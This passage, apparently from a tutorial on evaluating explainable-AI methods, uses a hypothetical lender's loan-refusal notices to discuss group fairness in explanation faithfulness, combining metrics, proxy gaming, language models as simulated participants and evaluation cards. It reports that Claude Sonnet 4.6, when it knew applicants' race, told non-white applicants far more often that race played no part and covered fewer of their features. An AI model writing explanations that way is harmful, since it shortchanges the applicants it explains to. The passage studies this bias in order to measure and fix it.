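The average looks good, but the smaller group receives 25 of the 70 wrong explanations, which is over a third, although it makes up only a tenth of the applicants. Balagopalan and colleagues propose two measures of this problem:

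- **Largest shortfall:** average faithfulness minus that of the worst-served group, here 93 − 75 = 18 points.
- **Average gap:** the mean difference over all pairs of groups, here 95 − 75 = 20 points.

These two measures are not enough, because the lender could reduce both to zero by making its explanations equally bad for everyone, so it should also report each group's figure. It should allow for chance too, since a result of 75% from 100 applicants has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way.

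Balagopalan and colleagues found large gaps in faithfulness between groups in some cases. When LIME explained a neural network that predicted bar exam results, faithfulness for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below average. With a simpler model, the shortfall was 2 points. SHAP had no gaps when its explanations used every feature, because its attributions add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the explanations used only some features, which matters for refusal notices because they name only a few factors. The worst-served group wasn't always the minority, so the lender should check every group.

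In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models use SHAP attributions to write explanations of refusals and other unfavourable decisions. On German credit data, GPT-4o mini named the most important factor correctly for 65% of women and 90% of men. It tended to put the applicant's checking account first whatever the attributions showed, and the account was the top factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women.

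Errors like this mostly came from the applicants' other details, so hiding their sex or age from the language model didn't remove the gaps in faithfulness. Using a more faithful model did, and the two most faithful, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant gaps on any of the four datasets.

The explanations showed other differences, however. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the race of applicants whom a law school had hypothetically rejected, it told 38% of non-white applicants that race or gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. These statements took up part of the 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the model knew their race and 28.0% when it didn't. Hiding race fixed this problem. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore recommend testing explanations with the protected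 attribute shown, hidden and swapped.

A swap test needs a suitable comparison. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, changed the name in descriptions of credit and other decisions and found an average difference of about 30 words between the two explanations. But the main test was only whether the size of the differences was above zero, so any variation in wording would count as a difference. The lender could instead measure how much explanations vary between two names from the same group, then check whether names from different groups produce larger differences.

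Explanations that are equally faithful for all groups may still be harder for some groups to use. Popoola and Sheppard call this a separate kind of unfairness and say no existing metric measures it. The lender can start by comparing groups on its test of whether volunteers find wrong entries in fictional files. If native English speakers find 65% of the errors and others find 40%, the lender probably needs to reword or translate its notices, because a more faithful attribution method wouldn't make them easier to read.

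## Combining, checking and reporting the metrics

Each metric has a bias, so the lender needs to choose metrics that aren't all biased in the same way. It also has to decide what to do when the metrics disagree, and report the results so that other people can check them.

### Metrics that fail differently

Deletion and comprehensiveness both replace features, so one badly chosen replacement value can distort both scores. Deletion has much less in common with a quiz for applicants. Adding near-duplicate metrics mostly adds work. For example, Saifullah and colleagues found that faithfulness correlation ranked explanation methods very similarly whether it altered 20%, 40% or 60% of the input, so one setting may be enough.

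Sokol and Vogt recommend testing the parts of an explanation system separately as well as together. At the lender, one part calculates the attributions and another turns them into a notice. The lender can test the calculation with computed metrics and the notice with readers. If applicants misunderstand a notice, the lender can tell whether to fix the calculation or the wording.

### How a single score hides a failure

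Several groups have proposed merging metrics into one number with weighted sums or harmonic means, but *Unifying VXAI* reports no consensus on how to do it. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) uses weighted rankings for complexity, faithfulness and stability to merge the outputs of several explanation methods. The merged explanation may be better balanced, but this approach doesn't show whether it is good enough to use.

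Suppose the lender scores two kinds of notice from 0 to 1:

| Notice | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Stability | Speed | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two reasons for everyone | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| Reasons calculated for each applicant | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | **0.73** |

The average ranks the fixed notice higher, although that notice is usually false. The other notice wins if faithfulness gets more than 30% of the weight and the other three metrics share the rest equally, so anyone who sets the weights after seeing the scores can pick the winner. The harmonic mean penalises very low scores and correctly ranks the other notice higher. But if the fixed notice scored 0.45 for faithfulness, its harmonic mean would be 0.77 and it would win again.

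### Minimum requirements and priorities

A better approach is to set minimum scores on some metrics, which high scores on other metrics can't offset. Among the explanations that meet these minimums, the lender can then choose the one that scores best on the metric closest to the goal. For a refusal notice, the minimum applies to faithfulness, and the lender chooses the explanation that helps applicants find the largest share of errors, though simplicity and speed can break ties.

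The lender should write down this order before it sees any results. It should also set few requirements, because a good explanation can fail any of them by chance. If a good explanation has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all.

When no single metric should decide, the lender can remove any explanation that scores worse than another on at least one metric and no better on the rest. The explanations that remain form the Pareto front. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) recommends ranking systems this way instead of averaging their scores. The method needs no weights, but it can exclude too few candidates. In the paper's human ratings of 15 question-answering systems, eight shared first place, including one that gave random answers with correct supporting evidence. The lender's fixed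 notice would also reach the front, since nothing beats it on simplicity. The lender should therefore first remove explanations that fail minimum requirements.

### When a proxy becomes a target

Schuff and colleagues also tested whether proxy scores match what people think of explanations. They used a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and mark the sentences supporting each answer. The leaderboard ranked systems by how much their answers and sentences overlapped with those human annotators had chosen. Seventy-five people rated ten of these systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the proxy scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Seven real systems got higher usability ratings than the annotators' answers and sentences.

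The leaderboard score also became less informative. Among earlier submissions it had a moderate positive correlation with people's ratings, but among later ones the correlation fell and sometimes turned negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Developers may have learned to raise the score without making explanations more useful. But the later systems' scores may also have been close to one another, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody had gamed the metric. Only five people rated each system, so the trend is suggestive at best.

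These results are several years old and concern one kind of metric, but two later studies also found poor agreement. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all three topics, only one of seven metrics correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. The diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with some ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. In tests of all 127 combinations of the metrics, adding more metrics didn't reliably improve predictions of people's ratings. The study could have missed modest relationships because it had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, but its results don't support composite scores.

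The other study is closer to the loan officers' work. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases included credit applications and real financial transactions. None of the eight versions of SHAP made people's decisions significantly more accurate than having no explanation, but several made people more confident. Standard metrics, including deletion, didn't predict which explanations people would find clear or feel confident using. That alone isn't a serious fault in a faithfulness metric, because a faithful explanation may rightly make someone less confident. Since no version significantly improved accuracy, the study reveals little about whether the metrics can identify explanations that help people decide more accurately.

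Schuff and colleagues recommend retesting proxies periodically. The lender should retest its proxies whenever the model, the explanation method or the audience changes. It can also withhold one metric from the developers so that they can't tune explanations to it.

### Language models in place of participants

Retesting would be much cheaper if language models could replace the human participants. Kenny and colleagues asked 14 language models to act as participants in adapted versions of five human studies, then compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations. They used rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

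| Purpose | What the human study compared | Average correlation | Models clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Explanations of a film recommendation | 0.76 | 13 of 14 |
| Teaching | Counterfactual, causal or no explanations | 0.71 | 11 of 14 |
| Reliance | AI advice with similar examples or feature scores, or no advice | 0.67 | 8 of 14 |
| Model improvement | Three dashboards for repairing a model | 0.57 | 5 of 14 |
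| Recourse | Changes of different sizes after a loan refusal | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

The averages are encouraging, but three of the studies had only three conditions each, so swapping two adjacent conditions in the ranking cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The recourse figure measures whether models, like people, were more willing to make smaller changes, not whether they agreed with people about the same changes. Kenny and colleagues also calculated their margins of error as if each human ranking were certain.

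Agreement was least certain for model improvement, where the human averages were close together. Two of the newer models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, had negative correlations there, although both reproduced the human order exactly for teaching and reliance. Kenny and colleagues left the reliance study's second task, matching biographies to professions, out of the main results. The language models did so well at this task without help that explanations could improve their answers only a little.

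A language model can misjudge people's scores and still rank explanations correctly. Its ranking of two explanations is sure to match people's if:

|error for explanation 1 − error for explanation 2| < |people's score for 1 − people's score for 2|

Suppose people get 70% of answers right with explanation 1 and 64% with explanation 2, a gap of six points. If the language model scores 85% and 75%, it overestimates people's accuracy by 15 and 11 points. These errors differ by only four points, so explanation 1 still ranks higher. If the model scores 85% and 87%, its errors differ by eight points and the ranking reverses. A difference above six points doesn't always reverse the ranking, though. If the model scores 93% and 75%, its errors differ by 12 points, but they widen the gap between the explanations to 18 points.

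The lender can't check this condition without knowing the human gap, which it wants to measure. Language models are therefore most useful for comparing very different explanations, where the gap is likely to be large. In Kenny and colleagues' data, models agreed with people more often when the human gap was larger. Running a language model more times doesn't remove its errors. A sample of 100 responses reproduced about 93% of the pairwise orderings from a model's full data, but those orderings may still differ from people's.

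Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show that language models can give realistic answers but estimate an experiment's effects poorly. They had three small, older models simulate 59,508 participants in experiments on climate attitudes in 62 countries. The simulated answers were nearly as close to people's real answers as those of simple statistical models, but the errors in the estimated effects were about twice as large. The language models also exaggerated the link between belief and action, with a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.11 among people. A simulated applicant who finds a notice convincing may therefore be too likely to act on it.

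A simulated person can also change between conditions. Lin, Yun and colleagues call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026). For example, a language model playing a loan officer might act like a more experienced officer after reading a technical explanation. The lender would then be comparing different simulated people as well as different explanations. Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated person about traits that the explanation can't affect, such as years of experience. If the answers differ between conditions by more than chance, the comparison is suspect. Specifying relevant traits in advance reduced the problem in their tests but didn't guarantee a fair comparison.

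Some researchers are more sceptical of synthetic participants. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) examined simulations of twelve real studies of where people click first on a page. It found many severe problems, including misleading clicks and misleading reasons for them, and concluded that synthetic participants are "particularly untenable". Language-model simulators also use their own shortcuts when predicting a model's decisions.

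A safer approach combines many simulated responses with a smaller human sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) both describe a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

Corrected average = model's average on all cases + average of (human result − model's prediction) on cases that have both

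Suppose a language model predicts whether readers will find the wrong entry in 1,000 fictional loan files for each notice, and people read a random 100 of those files:

| Notice | Model, all files | Model, files people read | People | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebic | 50% | 51% | 47% | 46% |
| New | 66% | 65% | 52% | 53% |

The uncorrected gain of 16 points would meet the lender's 15-point requirement, but the corrected gain is only seven points. The lender has to make the correction separately for each notice, because subtracting the same average error from both would leave the gain at 16. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise draws its human-checked cases at random within each condition. It describes an experiment in which uncorrected scores from language-model judges would have led to a spurious finding, although the judges generally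 agreed with human raters.

If the language model predicts people's responses poorly, the correction barely reduces the number of people the lender needs to test. Kenny and colleagues present their method as a complement to user testing. The lender can use language models to narrow down a list of very different explanations, but it should base its final claims on tests with people.

### Filling in an evaluation card

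Gipiškis and Kurasova propose the XAI Evaluation Card, a form for documenting a metric. They based it on model cards, which describe how a model performs and what it is for. Their example covers the deletion metric, and the last column shows what the lender might add.

| Field | Example for deletion | Lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metric name | Deletion area under the curve | Deletion; lower is better |
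| Target property | Faithfulness: whether the model needs the top features to stay confident | Same |
| Grounding level | Functionally grounded | Same, so it can't support claims about developers' understanding |
| Evaluation context | Attributions for single outputs, on images and text | Tree-based credit model with ten features |
| Assumptions | Removing important features weakens the output; the replacement value is meaningful | A typical approved applicant's values count as "removed" |
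| Implementation available? | Yes, with a link | Yes, with version and settings |
| Validation evidence | Very sensitive to the replacement value; moderate to high computing cost | How often applicants' own attributions beat swapped ones |
| Gaming risk | Choosing features whose removal makes the input look unnatural | Tuning attributions to the same replacement values |
| Known failure cases | Correlated features, because the model can use one that remains | Income and bank deposits |
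| Relationship to other metrics | Similar to comprehensiveness; often used with insertion; may disagree with faithfulness correlation | Agreement with comprehensiveness on the same files |
| Disagreement handling | Prefer deletion to insertion when the goal is to find features the model needs | Deletion for developers' rankings, comprehensiveness for notices |
| Limitations | May measure how well the model copes with missing data; don't use alone | Tests the order of features, not the sizes of attributions |

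The example also shows that the form needs a field for whether a high or low score is better. The entries on gaming risk and failure cases are written as if a high score is better, but a low score is better on the original deletion metric. A reader who missed the difference could pick the worst explanation.

Gipiškis and Kurasova designed the card for papers that introduce a metric, so the lender needs to add its passing score, the date it set that score, and the results. The people who chose a metric may be reluctant to describe how someone could cheat on it, so a colleague who didn't help choose it should fill in the gaming risk. A completed card gives the regulator specific assumptions to challenge, but it doesn't prove that the metric is valid.

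### The lender's complete plan

The table sets one minimum requirement and one deciding metric for each audience. The passing scores are examples, and a real lender should base its own on how serious different mistakes would be.

| | Applicants | Loan officers | Developers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Transparency | Trust, as sensible reliance | Predictability | Compliance and accountability |
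| **Claim** | Notices help people find wrong entries that caused a refusal | Explanations help officers overrule bad recommendations | Explanations of past decisions help developers predict new ones | Explanations reveal what caused refusals, including stand-ins for ethnicity |
| **Minimum requirement** | Comprehensiveness: correcting the two named factors lowers the risk score at least 90% as much as correcting the best pair | Over-reliance | Deletion | Sufficiency: the named factors alone still lead to refusal |
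| **Deciding metric** | Share of wrong entries that volunteers dispute | Cost of wrong final decisions | Accuracy on new decisions, half of them approvals | Share of models with a planted postcode rule that auditors flag |
| **Control condition** | Placebic notice of the same length | Recommendations without explanations | Same past decisions without explanations | Same data and approval rates without explanations |
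| **Known bias** | An alarming notice may make people dispute everything | Many bad recommendations make officers suspicious | The replacement value can pick the winner | Averages hide poor results for small groups |
| **Check** | Count disputes over correct entries | Keep the error rate near normal and give no feedback until the end | Use a second replacement value | Report every ethnic group, and include sound models |
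| **Passing score** | Requirement met in 95% of files; 15 points more errors found; at most 5 points more needless disputes | Over-reliance no higher than control; costs 5% lower than control and than following all advice | Deletion beats a fixed order with both values; 10 points more correct predictions | Requirement met in 90% of files in every group; 20 points more biased models flagged; at most 5 points more false alarms |

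The lender should also record how confident officers are in their wrong decisions, because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a rise in confidence. The checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues includes testing with users in the intended setting, so passing these tests shouldn't end the evaluation. Once the notices are in use, the lender can track how many real applicants dispute an entry and how often they are right.

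### A decision when the metrics disagree

The following results are invented. The lender tests two notices based on the same attributions. Notice A lists the top two factors. For notice B, a language model turns the attributions into sentences but sometimes replaces a factor with a less important one. Each notice, including the placebic one, goes to 400 volunteers, who each see one file with a wrong entry.

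| Invented result | Placebic | Notice A | Notice B | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files that meet the comprehensiveness requirement | – | **97%** | 88% | 95% |
| Wrong entries disputed | 40% | 46% | **58%** | 55% |
| Correct entries disputed | 10% | **11%** | **13%** | At most 15% |

Notice A is faithful enough but doesn't help people enough, and notice B has the opposite problem. Averaging the first two results for each notice would favour B, by 73% to 71.5%. But if the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, about 1,200 of them would get a B notice that fails the faithfulness requirement. The volunteers' success with B doesn't make up for this, because those 1,200 people might check the wrong entries. The lender should reject B because it decided in advance that faithfulness was a minimum requirement.

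It can't reject both notices, because the law requires it to give reasons. It should send A for now and claim only that A passed the faithfulness requirement, not that A helps people find errors. Meanwhile, developers can write a program that puts A's factors into sentences like B's, so that the wording can't change the reasons.

The lender then has to run both tests again on the new notice, with new files and new volunteers. B's 18-point gain has a margin of error of about seven points, so the real gain could be below 15 points. Four times as many volunteers would halve the margin. The lender should also report every attempt, including the failures. If a useless notice had a 5% chance of passing each time, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.
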